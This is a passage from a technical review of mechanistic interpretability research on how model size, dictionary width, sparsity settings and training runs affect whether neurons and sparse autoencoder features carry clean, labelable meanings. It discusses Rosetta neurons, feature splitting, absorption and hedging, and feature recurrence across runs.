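3. Keep a pair of neurons only if each is the other's best match.

The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. For each combination of families, the number of Rosetta neurons R followed a power law in x, the average number of neurons in the two models:

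R = c x^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

An exponent below 1 means that Rosetta neurons become more numerous but also a smaller share of the total. If the total rises fiftyfold, from 40,000 neurons to 2 million, and α = 0.6, the number of Rosetta neurons grows about tenfold, so their share falls to about a fifth of what it was. Image models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range.

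The number of matches could rise with model size simply because larger models have more candidates for a match. To test this, Dravid and colleagues repeated the procedure on untrained networks and found few matches and no trend with size. They also shuffled the text positions in one of two trained models, so that its activations no longer lined up with the other's, and found only 20 to 100 matches. The trend therefore depends on what the models learned.

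The power laws fit the counts closely (R² is about 0.99), but some of the curves have only three points, and almost any smooth trend fits three points well. The similar exponents across model families are better evidence. In DINOv3, a family of image models, the number of Rosetta neurons didn't rise steadily with size, although its predecessor, DINOv2, followed the usual trend. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is DINOv3's training, which constrains the model's intermediate activations. If so, the effect of size depends on how the models are trained.

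### Two groups of neurons that grow apart

The allocation model predicts that Rosetta neurons become cleaner as model size increases, while the other neurons stay mixed. To test this, Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity, or how concentrated a neuron's response is on one kind of input or output, using different measures for language and image models.

In a language model, each neuron writes to the model's activations in a fixed direction, and each token in the vocabulary has a direction that makes it more likely as the next token. Let sᵥ be the cosine between the neuron's direction and that of token v. The measure is the excess kurtosis of these cosines over the whole vocabulary:

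K = mean of (sᵥ − s̄)⁴ / [mean of (sᵥ − s̄)²]² − 3

K is zero for a bell curve and large when a few tokens activate the neuron very differently from the rest. In Pythia, the average K of Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while the average for the other neurons fell and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern.

Kurtosis measures concentration, so a neuron with high kurtosis can still have more than one meaning. Suppose a neuron has a cosine of 0.2 with 50 tokens out of 50,000, and its other cosines vary as they would for random directions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, K is about 19 whether all 50 tokens are about dates or half are about dates and half are Korean.

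The number of dimensions also affects K. Random directions are closer to perpendicular when there are more dimensions, so the same cosine of 0.2 stands out more in a larger model. With 512 dimensions, the neuron in the example would have a K of only 0.3. Some of the rise among Rosetta neurons could therefore come from the extra dimensions. The low values for the other neurons don't rule this out, because extra dimensions wouldn't raise K much for a neuron without any outstanding tokens. Comparing the cosines themselves across model sizes would help separate the two effects.

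K also doesn't depend on the input. A neuron could have one meaning and a K near zero if it responds to "shall" in contracts and passes that information to later layers instead of promoting particular tokens.

For image models, GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron had one meaning, based on the neuron's top twenty images. It did this for five sets of 100 Rosetta neurons and five sets of 100 other neurons at each model size. The share with one meaning rose with size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others in OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image-generating models.

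Dravid and colleagues checked the judge by having it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the contrast was easy, because half of the new images were the neuron's next strongest and the other half came from the weaker half of its range. They also ran the check on only one of the smaller models, so it's unknown whether the judge is equally reliable at every size. The judge also passed fewer neurons of either kind when given more images, although the gap between the two groups remained.

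The images also changed with size, because each pair's image-generating model produced them and larger pairs had a different generator. This can't easily explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions, since the images were the same for both groups at each size, but it makes the rise or fall of either group harder to interpret.

None of these measurements follows a particular neuron from a small model to a large one. Dravid and colleagues identified a new set of Rosetta neurons at each size, so the average could rise either because a given concept gets a cleaner neuron or because the set includes different concepts. They describe their results as population trends.

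The distinction between the groups matters for anyone who samples neurons at random. Take some invented numbers that agree with an exponent of about 0.6:

| | Small model (40,000 neurons) | Large model (2 million neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons that are Rosetta neurons | 20% | 4% |
| Rosetta neurons with one meaning | 60% | 80% |
| Other neurons with one meaning | 30% | 20% |
| All neurons with one meaning | 36% | 22% |

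The large model is harder to label in the sense that a randomly chosen neuron is less likely to have one meaning than in the small model, although the reverse is true of Rosetta neurons. The large model still has far more neurons with one meaning and a clear label, roughly 450,000 compared with 14,400.

### Larger models and context

Model size also changes which kinds of text the Rosetta neurons respond to. Dravid and colleagues took the twenty passages that most strongly activated each Rosetta neuron in Pythia and sorted them by source into their five categories. They then divided each category's share of these passages by its share of all tokens. Mathematics makes up 3.2% of the tokens, for example, so if 9.6% of the top passages were mathematical, the result would be 3.

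As the models grew, code and mathematics took up more of the top passages relative to their frequency, and general prose and conversation took up less. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of data for the same number of tokens, so the shift did not come from the larger models training on more code. Random samples of 1,000 other neurons showed no such shift. The results for Qwen2.5 were similar.

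The categories are rough. "Mathematics" consists of a single collection, DM Mathematics, while formal text includes both legal texts and scientific papers from all fields, so the results can't show whether larger models have more Rosetta neurons for legal prose. Because the researchers looked only at the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, a neuron they counted under code could still respond weakly to many other kinds of text.

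Dravid and colleagues did test individual neurons on a whole collection, CodeSearchNet, which contains functions in six programming languages. They chose one Rosetta neuron and one other neuron from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B, both with top passages that a language model had labelled as JavaScript. For each neuron, they ranked the functions by its average activation and kept the top ones until they had as many tokens as the collection contains in JavaScript.

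The Rosetta neuron recovered the JavaScript functions with an F1 score of 0.98. The other neuron scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 from random selection, because it also responded to other code, especially web languages such as PHP. Precision and recall are nearly equal with this procedure, so about 98% of what the first neuron selected was JavaScript, compared with about 9% for the second.

They also continued training a GPT-2 model on each selection and measured its perplexity (prediction error; lower is better) on new JavaScript. Perplexity was 3.02 with the Rosetta neuron's selection, 3.23 with the other neuron's and 3.01 with all the genuine JavaScript.

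The two neurons had much the same label and came from the same layer of the same model, so model size can't explain the difference between them. The second neuron's label was too narrow because it was based only on top passages. An experiment on two neurons in one model can't show a trend with size, but it does show how specific a neuron in a fairly large model can be. Someone who expected the Rosetta neuron to respond to program code in general would find it weakly active or inactive on most of the collection, and might wrongly call it unreliable.

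A feature's label can be clearer in a larger model, or it can depend more on context. If a large model has a feature for duties only in contracts and a small model has one for duties everywhere, the label "duties" fits the small model's feature better, even though the large model's feature may be just as consistent.

### Earlier studies of size

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started from concepts and looked for the neurons that represent them. They chose more than 100 properties of text, such as being in French, being Python code or containing a past-tense verb. For each property, they trained a linear classifier to detect it from only k neurons. If a classifier with k = 1 does well, one neuron carries most of the information. They ran this test on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

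On average, larger models represented the properties with fewer neurons, which fits the small-model version of the size explanation. Some properties had a dedicated neuron only in larger models, and others split into finer properties, but many stayed the same or varied without a clear pattern.

Splitting can make a label fit poorly in a larger model. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron with high precision but low recall for "French" may represent something more specific, such as French nouns. If a small model has one neuron for French and a larger model has separate neurons for French nouns and French verbs, each of the larger model's neurons will have low recall for "French". These neurons are no more polysemantic than the small model's neuron, but they depend on more context.

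Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, started from neurons and reached the opposite conclusion. They wanted to improve models by suppressing monosemantic neurons, on the theory that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer of them. To test the theory, they picked 1,000 neurons at random from each of six Pythia models and gave every activation z a score:

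φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

Here z̄ is the neuron's average activation and S² its variance. For each neuron, they found the property with the highest average φ from a fixed list, such as the nine languages in a set of European Parliament documents. They then compared the scores on texts with that property to the scores on all texts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, fell as the models grew, so a typical neuron's best property stood out less.

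This statistic can also fall when a neuron becomes more specific. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of texts in nine languages, and a neuron is active on every French text and no others. The statistic is 0.89. If the neuron is active on only a fifth of the French texts, say those about farming, the statistic drops to 0.18, though the neuron still has one meaning. But splitting can't be the whole explanation, because the average φ rises slightly in this example, from 8 to 8.8, while Wang and colleagues found that it fell too.

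The results of Wang and colleagues and those of Gurnee and colleagues are compatible, since both fit the allocation model, in which a random sample of neurons becomes more mixed as model size increases while the best neuron for a given concept becomes cleaner. A researcher studying "obligation" should therefore follow that concept across model sizes, while one who wants to know what share of a model's neurons they can label should take a random sample.

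The same reasoning may explain why the scores of Bills and colleagues fell, though their labels may also have become worse. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested their GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. Bills and colleagues also raised scores without changing the size of the subject model, by revising labels in light of counterexamples, using a more capable explainer, or training the subject model with a different activation function.

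Two other studies found no consistent effect. Zimmermann (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used a psychophysical experiment to measure how interpretable nine varied image models were to people. Neither model size nor training set size made a difference, and the newest models seemed even less interpretable than older ones. One would expect a flat average either if some neurons became cleaner and others more mixed in about equal measure, or if size had no effect on any of them.

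Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, used a measure that requires no text at all. It multiplies a neuron's constant b by the length of its list of input weights. A simplified theory, in which n concepts that never occur together share two dimensions, gives

b‖w‖ = cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

The product is 0.33 for three concepts, 0 for four and −1 for six, so a lower value suggests a more mixed neuron. By this measure, Pythia-410M was more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B was less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. The two larger GPT-2 models were more monosemantic than GPT-2 Medium, while the still larger GPT-Neo-2.7B was less so.

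Yan and colleagues conclude that model size has no clear relationship with monosemanticity, and that comparisons between models may be unreliable because the models differ in training data and methods. This concern is sound for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo but less convincing for the Pythia models, which share their training data. For Pythia, the measure of monosemanticity may be flawed. In Jermyn and colleagues' most monosemantic toy networks, b started out negative. If it stayed negative during training, those networks would have scored as the most polysemantic on this measure.

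The irregular order of the Pythia models still shows that two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Comparing only the 410-million and 6.9-billion models would suggest that size makes neurons more mixed, while comparing only the 1-billion and 1.4-billion models would suggest the opposite.

### High scores without learning

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a further problem with automatic scores for dictionary features when they labelled features in randomised models, as they report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of them. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers. In another they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each token,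 and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model random numbers in place of the embeddings, with new numbers each time a token occurred.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features sampled from each dictionary. Only the control's fuzzing scores stayed near chance, and in many settings the random networks' scores were similar to the trained model's. Detection gave similar results.

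The labels did describe something real. A random network receives the same text as a trained one, and a given token always starts from the same numbers. Some of this regularity survives the random layers, so a sparse autoencoder can find features that are active on one particular token. "The word 'table'" is an accurate label for such a feature and easily passes a fuzzing test. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks merely preserve the sparse structure of their input or add to it.

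To tell simple features from more abstract ones, they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and a feature whose activation is spread evenly over 16 tokens has an entropy of 4 bits. The score and the entropy together separated the three cases better than either did alone.

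| Network | Fuzzing score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | Often similar to trained | Low |
| Trained, with random inputs | Near chance | High |

High entropy alone is therefore not a sign of abstraction, since noise also produces it.

Scores rose with model size for the random networks as well as the trained ones, so a higher score for a larger model is not evidence that it learned clearer features. Heap and colleagues suspect that the dictionaries are part of the cause. They made each dictionary 64 times as wide as the model's activations, so larger models got wider dictionaries, whose features may be more specific and easier to label.

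Second, the gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models than in the largest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trained model's score rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while the random network's rises from 0.60 to 0.78. The trained model's advantage then falls from 0.10 to 0.02. This doesn't show that training contributed less to the larger model, because its features may have become more abstract. A feature for sarcasm is harder to label than a feature for the word "table", so learning more abstract features can lower a model's score.

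A researcher who compares scores across model sizes should at least report the scores of a random network at each size. Heap and colleagues recommend such baselines in general, but say their results don't mean sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features. They tested only Pythia models. They also looked at averages, so an individual feature with a high score may still represent something the model learned.

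Their result is also limited to explanation scores. Dravid and colleagues' matching procedure found few matches between untrained networks and many between trained ones. Finding a feature again in another trained model is therefore better evidence of learning than a high score for its label. However, the two studies examined different kinds of unit, and nobody seems to have compared the methods on the same features.

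### What a fair comparison keeps the same

A comparison between sizes can only isolate the effect of size if little else changes.

| Keep the same | Because otherwise |
|---|---|
| Training data and method | A larger model may have a feature for contracts because it read more of them |
| Relative depth | Early layers of one model may be set against middle layers of the other |
| Dictionary width and sparsity | A wider dictionary may separate meanings that a narrow one joins |
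| Explainer and scorer | A better explainer can find a pattern that was there all along |
| Test corpus | The passages may activate different parts of a feature's range |
| The individual feature | An average can fall while the feature in question becomes clearer |

Model families such as Pythia address most of the first row. But models trained on the same amount of data may not be equally well trained, since a larger language model may need longer training, as the largest toy networks perhaps did.

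One can compare layers across models by relative depth, which is a layer's number, counting from zero, divided by the number of the last layer. Layer 6 is at 0.55 in a model with 12 layers and at 0.17 in one with 36. This matters because Gurnee and colleagues found signs of much more superposition in the first quarter of the layers, while neurons for broad contexts such as Python code were mostly in the middle. Relative depth is only a rough guide, since Dravid and colleagues found no depth profile for Rosetta neurons that held at every size. Labelling a few neighbouring layers in each model would show whether the result depends on the exact choice of layer.

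No single dictionary width is right for comparing models of different sizes. If both dictionaries have the same number of features, each feature in the larger model's dictionary may have to cover more concepts. If the number of features is instead a fixed multiple of each model's dimensions, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments, the larger model gets more features. A conclusion is safer if it holds under both arrangements.

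The last row of the table is the hardest to satisfy. Dravid and colleagues' procedure could match features between a small and a large model of the same family, but they used it on models of about equal size. It also keeps at most one partner for each neuron, which would hide a split. Suppose a small model's feature is active equally often on duties and on dates, and the larger model has a separate feature for each. If all three features are rare and either on or off, the small model's feature has a correlation of about 0.71 with each of the larger model's features, and the procedure would discard at least one of the two pairs.

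The correlation also does not distinguish mixing from context dependence. If the small model's feature is active on all passages about duties and the large model's only on those in contracts, which are half of them, the correlation is again 0.71. The difference shows in the passages where only the small model's feature is active, which are about dates if the feature is mixed and about duties outside contracts if the large model's feature depends on context.

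Matching also favours features that were clean to begin with. In Dravid and colleagues' theory, the expected correlation between two neurons for the same concept depends on their isolation scores s and s′:

correlation = 1 / √[(1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′)]

For the small and large models in the earlier example, this gives 0.91 for the concept at rank 4, 0.63 for the one at rank 8, and 0 for the one at rank 15, which the small model doesn't isolate at all. So the features most likely to be mixed for lack of capacity are also the hardest to match. A study that kept only strong matches would tend to find that size makes little difference.

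One way around this is to start from the concept, as Gurnee and colleagues did. For "obligation", a researcher could collect passages with and without duties and find the neuron in each model that best separates them. The passages without duties have to be chosen carefully. In Gurnee and colleagues' example, a search for a "politician" neuron that compares politicians' names with random tokens may find a neuron for people in general, because few random tokens refer to people. Similarly, if all the passages without duties were casual, the search for "obligation" could find a neuron for formal prose.

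Suppose a researcher did this for five Pythia models, using the same passages. If the best neuron for duties also responded to dates in the three smallest models but not in the two largest, lack of capacity would reasonably explain the mixture. If the neuron responded to duties in any kind of text in the small models, but only to duties in contracts in the large ones, size would have made the feature more dependent on context. The researcher would then need a longer label, such as "duties in contracts", rather than an even larger model, which might divide the concept further.

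## Evidence from dictionaries of different width and from repeated training

Researchers can train many sparse autoencoders on the same activations, varying the dictionary's width, the number of features active at once, or only the random seed. Each of these differences can make a feature's label more or less clear, even though the subject model stays the same.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

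In feature splitting, one feature in a narrow dictionary becomes several in a wider one. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, in a narrow dictionary and three in a wider one, for letters, digits and encoded text. The label "base64 text" fits each of the three poorly. If the three are equally common, the label covers three times as many cases as any one of them, so its precision for each is only 33%. Someone looking for a general base64 feature in the wider dictionary would find three that each depend on context.

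In absorption, the general feature remains but is inactive on some of its cases because a more specific feature covers them. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a feature that seems to represent cities in the USA but is inactive on New York and Detroit, which have their own features. The penalty on activity causes this. Suppose a text mentions American cities 100 times, and 30 of those mentions are of New York. If the general feature is active every time and the New York feature 30 times, the dictionary uses 130 activations. If the New York feature's direction also includes "American city", the general feature can stay inactive on those 30 mentions, and the dictionary achieves an equally good reconstruction with only 100 activations.

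A feature that activates on Chicago and other American cities may not activate on New York, even if the subject model represents both as American cities. An explainer given only activating passages will produce the label "cities in the USA" and miss this gap, which will look like context dependence to anyone who then tests the label on New York. The sign of absorption is another feature that is active in the gap and contributes the missing concept to the reconstruction.

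Hedging happens when a dictionary is too narrow to give two correlated concepts a feature each. Ideally, it would represent one and ignore the other, but a blend reduces the reconstruction error. In one example from Chanin and colleagues, a dictionary has a single feature for two concepts, a general one that occurs alone 30% of the time and a specific one that occurs only together with it, 10% of the time. Call them "duty" and "deadline", since every deadline is a duty. Let the feature's direction be

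d = cos θ · duty + sin θ · deadline

where the two concepts are perpendicular directions of length 1. If the encoder and decoder both use d, and we leave out the constants, the expected squared error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

A pure duty feature (θ = 0) has an error of 0.1. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when θ is about 17°, so training favours a duty feature with some deadline mixed in. This feature's value is 0.96 on an ordinary duty and 1.25 on a deadline. The passages with the highest values will therefore all contain deadlines, and an explainer may write "deadlines" for a feature that mostly represents duty.

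Concepts that occur together less often than chance cause a different distortion. When Chanin and colleagues made the second concept rarer in the presence of the first, the first concept's feature acquired a negative component of the second. If casual wording is rarer around duties than elsewhere, a narrow dictionary could similarly produce a duty feature that casual wording suppresses. In a chat, the feature's value might fall below the cutoff, so the feature would appear to depend on register.

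| | Effect of a wider dictionary | Trace in the label | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | More of it | The old label is too broad for each new feature | Several features that together cover the old one |
| Absorption | More of it | The label fits, with unexplained exceptions | A specific feature active at the exceptions |
| Hedging | Less of it | The label drifts towards a related concept or seems to exclude one | A component of that concept in both encoder and decoder |

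To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary, added 64 features, and continued training both the original and the extended version. If the old features had contained parts of the concepts that the new ones represent, they should lose those parts. The researchers measured how far the old features' directions shifted along those of the new features, and subtracted the shift along 64 random directions.

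The experiments on Gemma 2 2B used dictionary widths from 128 to 65,536. Hedging occurred in every dictionary but was much greater at widths of 4,096 and below. The number of active features and the choice of layer mattered much less. A separate test added one feature to a dictionary of 8,192. The new feature responded to links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old feature that lost the largest component along the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. The toy example predicts this kind of relationship, although a shift in direction doesn't show how much a label would change.

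Widening a dictionary can reduce hedging, but it also allows more absorption. Matryoshka dictionaries, which contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, force the first few features to reconstruct the activations on their own. This discourages the gaps that absorption leaves in general features, but the inner dictionaries are narrow, which causes hedging. Chanin and colleagues got better results on most of their tests by giving the inner dictionaries less weight, so that the two distortions partly cancelled out. They don't expect one weighting to work for every feature.

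### Too few or too many active features

A dictionary can be wide enough and still mix concepts if the researcher sets the number of active features wrongly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied this using artificial activations with known concepts. The smallest case had five concepts, with an average of two present at a time. A dictionary with an average of two active features found all five. When the average was 1.8, the features for four of the concepts each included part of the fifth, which was correlated with those four. The researchers had started this dictionary at the correct solution, and training moved it away.

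They repeated the experiment with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average.

| Active features allowed | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every feature mixed |
| 11 | Every concept recovered |
| 18 | Some features mixed, many correct |

When limited to five active features, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true concepts had an error of 4.88. This agrees with the earlier finding that a joint feature can be both sparser and more accurate than clean ones. Researchers often compare dictionaries by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

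Starting with too many active features and reducing the number to 11 during training still gave the correct dictionary. Starting with too few and increasing the number didn't, because many features remained mixed.

Nobody knows how many concepts are present in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign. If many features contain parts of the same concepts, their directions should be more alike. In the artificial data, the average absolute cosine between pairs of features was indeed lowest at 11 active features. For Gemma 2 2B, a related measure identified the number of active features at which small sets of features were best at detecting known concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most dictionaries in common use have too few active features.

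If so, many mixed features come from a setting that the researcher chose. But there can be a correct number only if there is a fixed list of concepts to count. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the activation at "Canada" might combine "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Whether "noun" and "proper noun" would count as one concept or two again depends on how finely we divide concepts, and we can't determine that from the agreement between their two measures on Gemma.

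### Cleaner features with more gaps

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. For each category in a dataset, such as nouns or verbs, they listed the 80 features with the highest average activation and measured how much the lists overlapped. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% for the model's own neurons and 18% for the narrower dictionary. The wider dictionary had less overlap than the narrower one in this dataset and the other four.

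Another score measures how well each feature's activation values separate the categories, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). For news articles sorted by topic, the average score was 0.37 for neurons, 0.65 for the narrower dictionary and 0.71 for the wider one.

Part of the last increase may come from the scoring method. Fereidouni and colleagues give a feature a score of 1 if it is active in only one category, which can easily happen by chance if the feature is active on just a few tokens. Features in wider dictionaries tend to be rarer, so more of them may score 1 for this reason. The wider dictionary also had fewer features active at once (93 against 116), so width was not the only difference.

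A feature that responds to only one category may still fail to respond to most examples of that category. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this without using labels.

1. Collect 15 short passages that activate a feature, ten of them from the top of its range.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new passages of the same kind.
3. Run the new passages through the subject model. The feature's sensitivity is the share of them that activate it.

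Most of the features tested in a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B did well. However, 82 of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The low sensitivity did not obviously come from flaws in the new passages. Human judges compared 62 of the new passages that failed to activate the feature with the activating ones, without knowing which kind they were reading, and called 79% indistinguishable. They said the same of 83% of the passages that did activate the feature.

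Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell as width increased in smaller dictionaries of seven designs, including matryoshka dictionaries. At a fixed width, dictionaries with more active features had higher sensitivity.

Tian and colleagues excluded from the comparison rare features and those that often became inactive when the surrounding text was cut to ten tokens on either side. These exclusions removed 51% of features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. The removed features included those most dependent on distant context, so the results provide little evidence about that group. However, the decline with width persisted after the researchers accounted for how often features were active.

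The test can help to distinguish low sensitivity from context dependence, which look similar because in both cases the feature is inactive on text that fits its label. If a feature responds to duties only in contracts, all 15 examples will come from contracts, and GPT-4.1-mini will probably write more contracts. The feature should then have high sensitivity, and fail only when someone asks for the same duties in a chat. If it fails on close imitations of its own examples, register is an unlikely reason. A specific feature that is active on the failed passages would suggest absorption, which Tian and colleagues describe as one cause of low sensitivity.

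### Training a dictionary to separate senses

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to prevent mixed features during training. The method trains a second, much smaller autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features. If the small autoencoder can rebuild a direction from a few parts that other features share, the direction is probably a blend. The first autoencoder therefore pays a penalty for each feature i:

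pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here d̂ᵢ is the rebuilt direction and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. The penalty is close to 1 when the rebuilding succeeds and close to 0 when it fails. The two autoencoders are trained in turn. For GPT-2 Large, the first has 20,480 features and the second has 1,800.

Where an ordinary dictionary for GPT-2 Large had one feature for "let", the new one had separate features for suggestions ("Let's go"), changes of topic ("Let me now turn to") and permission. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature for "cookies" became one for food and two for browser cookies. Levinson found these cases by looking for ordinary features whose activity correlated strongly with that of several new ones.

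To measure the gain over the whole dictionary, Levinson averaged the absolute correlation between the activity of every pair of features in GPT-2 Large. The average was 7.5% lower than in an ordinary dictionary. In a version of fuzzing, a language model also used each feature's label to tell a genuine passage from one with its most active tokens replaced at random. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, or by 7.6%, but the new feature scored higher in only 51.6% of matched pairs. The squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

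The first figure depends heavily on which ordinary dictionary serves as the baseline. Four other ordinary dictionaries had an average correlation of about 0.00215, compared with 0.00227 for the one in the main comparison and about 0.00210 for the new dictionary. Unless Levinson calculated these figures differently, the reduction relative to the average of those four is only about 2%.

The scores for the split features are also mixed.

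| Word | Ordinary feature | New features |
|---|---|---|
| let | 0.64 | 0.65 (suggestion), 0.27 (change of topic), 0.50 (permission) |
| too | 0.73 | 0.68 ("too hot"), 0.17 ("me too") |
| cookies | 0.49 | 0.55 (food), 0.35 and 0.54 (web) |

The label for the ordinary "too" feature mentions only excess, as in "too hot", but the feature's activity correlated more strongly with the new "me too" feature (0.80) than with the one for excess (0.71). The label therefore omits one of the feature's two senses, yet it got the highest score in the table, perhaps because naming the word was enough to score well.

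The correlations also suggest that the separation of "cookies" is incomplete. The ordinary feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the food feature and 0.88 with one of the web features. The squares of these correlations add up to 1.3, but they could not exceed 1 if the food and web features were never active on the same token. The two must often be active together, which fits the web feature's label of "weaker for food mentions" rather than inactive. Levinson notes that the Gemma dictionaries had not finished training and calls the results for that model directional.

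If the new dictionary distinguishes biscuits from browser files even a little better, the ordinary feature mixes the two at least partly because of the dictionary it came from.

### Do features recur between training runs?

Two training runs with the same subject model, data and settings can produce different features if they start from different random weights. A label for a feature that appears in only one run may describe an accident of training. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report how far features recur. Their measure pairs each feature direction aᵢ in one dictionary with a direction bⱼ in another and averages the absolute cosine over the best one-to-one pairing:

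consistency = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

The researchers trained several kinds of dictionary with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M. TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero, had the highest consistency, at about 0.80. The researchers chose the settings that gave each kind its highest consistency, so this figure reflects favourable settings.

Common features recurred more reliably than rare ones. In the TopK dictionaries, the average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest group, active up to 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most common. Paired features with a higher cosine also had more similar labels. A language model rated the similarity of each pair's labels from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for those with a cosine of around 0.1. If labels from two runs disagree, a researcher should first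 check the cosine, because the labels may describe different features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied unstable features, which don't recur across training runs. They found that these features are mostly rare, respond to surface patterns in the text, and individually contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. But as a group they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. For example, one run might have separate features for duty and formality, while a second run has one feature for their sum and one for their difference. Each feature then has a cosine of only 0.71 with its closest match in the other run, although both pairs span the same plane. The labels would differ between the runs even though the subject model represents the same information.

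Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of training data matters too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, they compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. They paired each dictionary's features with reference features twice, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A feature has the same counterpart if both pairings match it to the same reference feature, and it is a strict match if both cosine similarities also exceed 0.7. The results for Gemma 2 2B were as follows.

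| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same counterpart | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: same counterpart | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens, and ReLU is the standard design. Reconstruction was often close to the reference's with far less data than strict matching required. Absorption did not consistently decrease with more data, so longer training does not reliably fix a general feature with gaps.

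Having the same counterpart means little by itself. A medium-strength pair in the ReLU dictionaries was labeled "words related to medical topics" in one dictionary and "mathematical expressions, code snippets" in the other, but a pair with cosines above 0.8 had nearly identical labels about comparative adjectives.

Even the strict matches may overstate how well features recur. In two of the three example pairs, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless training had started from the same random weights. Dictionaries trained from different random weights would probably have fewer matches. Training a second dictionary on 500 million tokens from new random weights would show how high the match rate can go.

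### What recurrence can and can't establish

Song and colleagues treat recurrence across training runs as a practical substitute for knowing the true concepts, with some support from artificial data. When the dictionary had as many features as there were concepts, agreement between runs rose and fell with how well the features matched the concepts. But a feature can be accurate without being stable across runs. When there were twice as many features as concepts, the features matched the concepts well (0.95) but agreed less between runs (0.77), because several features could represent the same concept and different runs learned different ones.

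A stable feature can also be mixed. In these experiments, Song and colleagues drew concepts at random within groups, so particular pairs had no strong tendency to occur together. In language, duty and formality do tend to occur together, and every run on the same text encounters that correlation. Hedging and the mixing caused by too few active features both reduce the reconstruction error, so training favors the same blend in separate runs. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started a dictionary from the correct concepts, training still mixed them. If ten runs all contain a feature for formal duties, it probably didn't arise by chance, but it may still combine two concepts. Changing the width or the number of active features is a better test, because it changes how much mixing reduces the error.

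### The dispute over a single right dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that increasing a dictionary's width is unlikely to produce a canonical set of features. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into simpler ones).

One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to add features from a wider one. In GPT-2 Small, adding a feature from a 1,536-feature dictionary to a 768-feature one sometimes improved the reconstruction, which means that the narrow dictionary had lacked that information. Features usually had this effect if their highest cosine similarity with any existing feature was below 0.7. More similar features tended to make the reconstruction worse because they repeated information already there. Wider dictionaries added new information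 at each step up to 12,288 features. This is convincing evidence that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, though it doesn't prove that every wider one would be.

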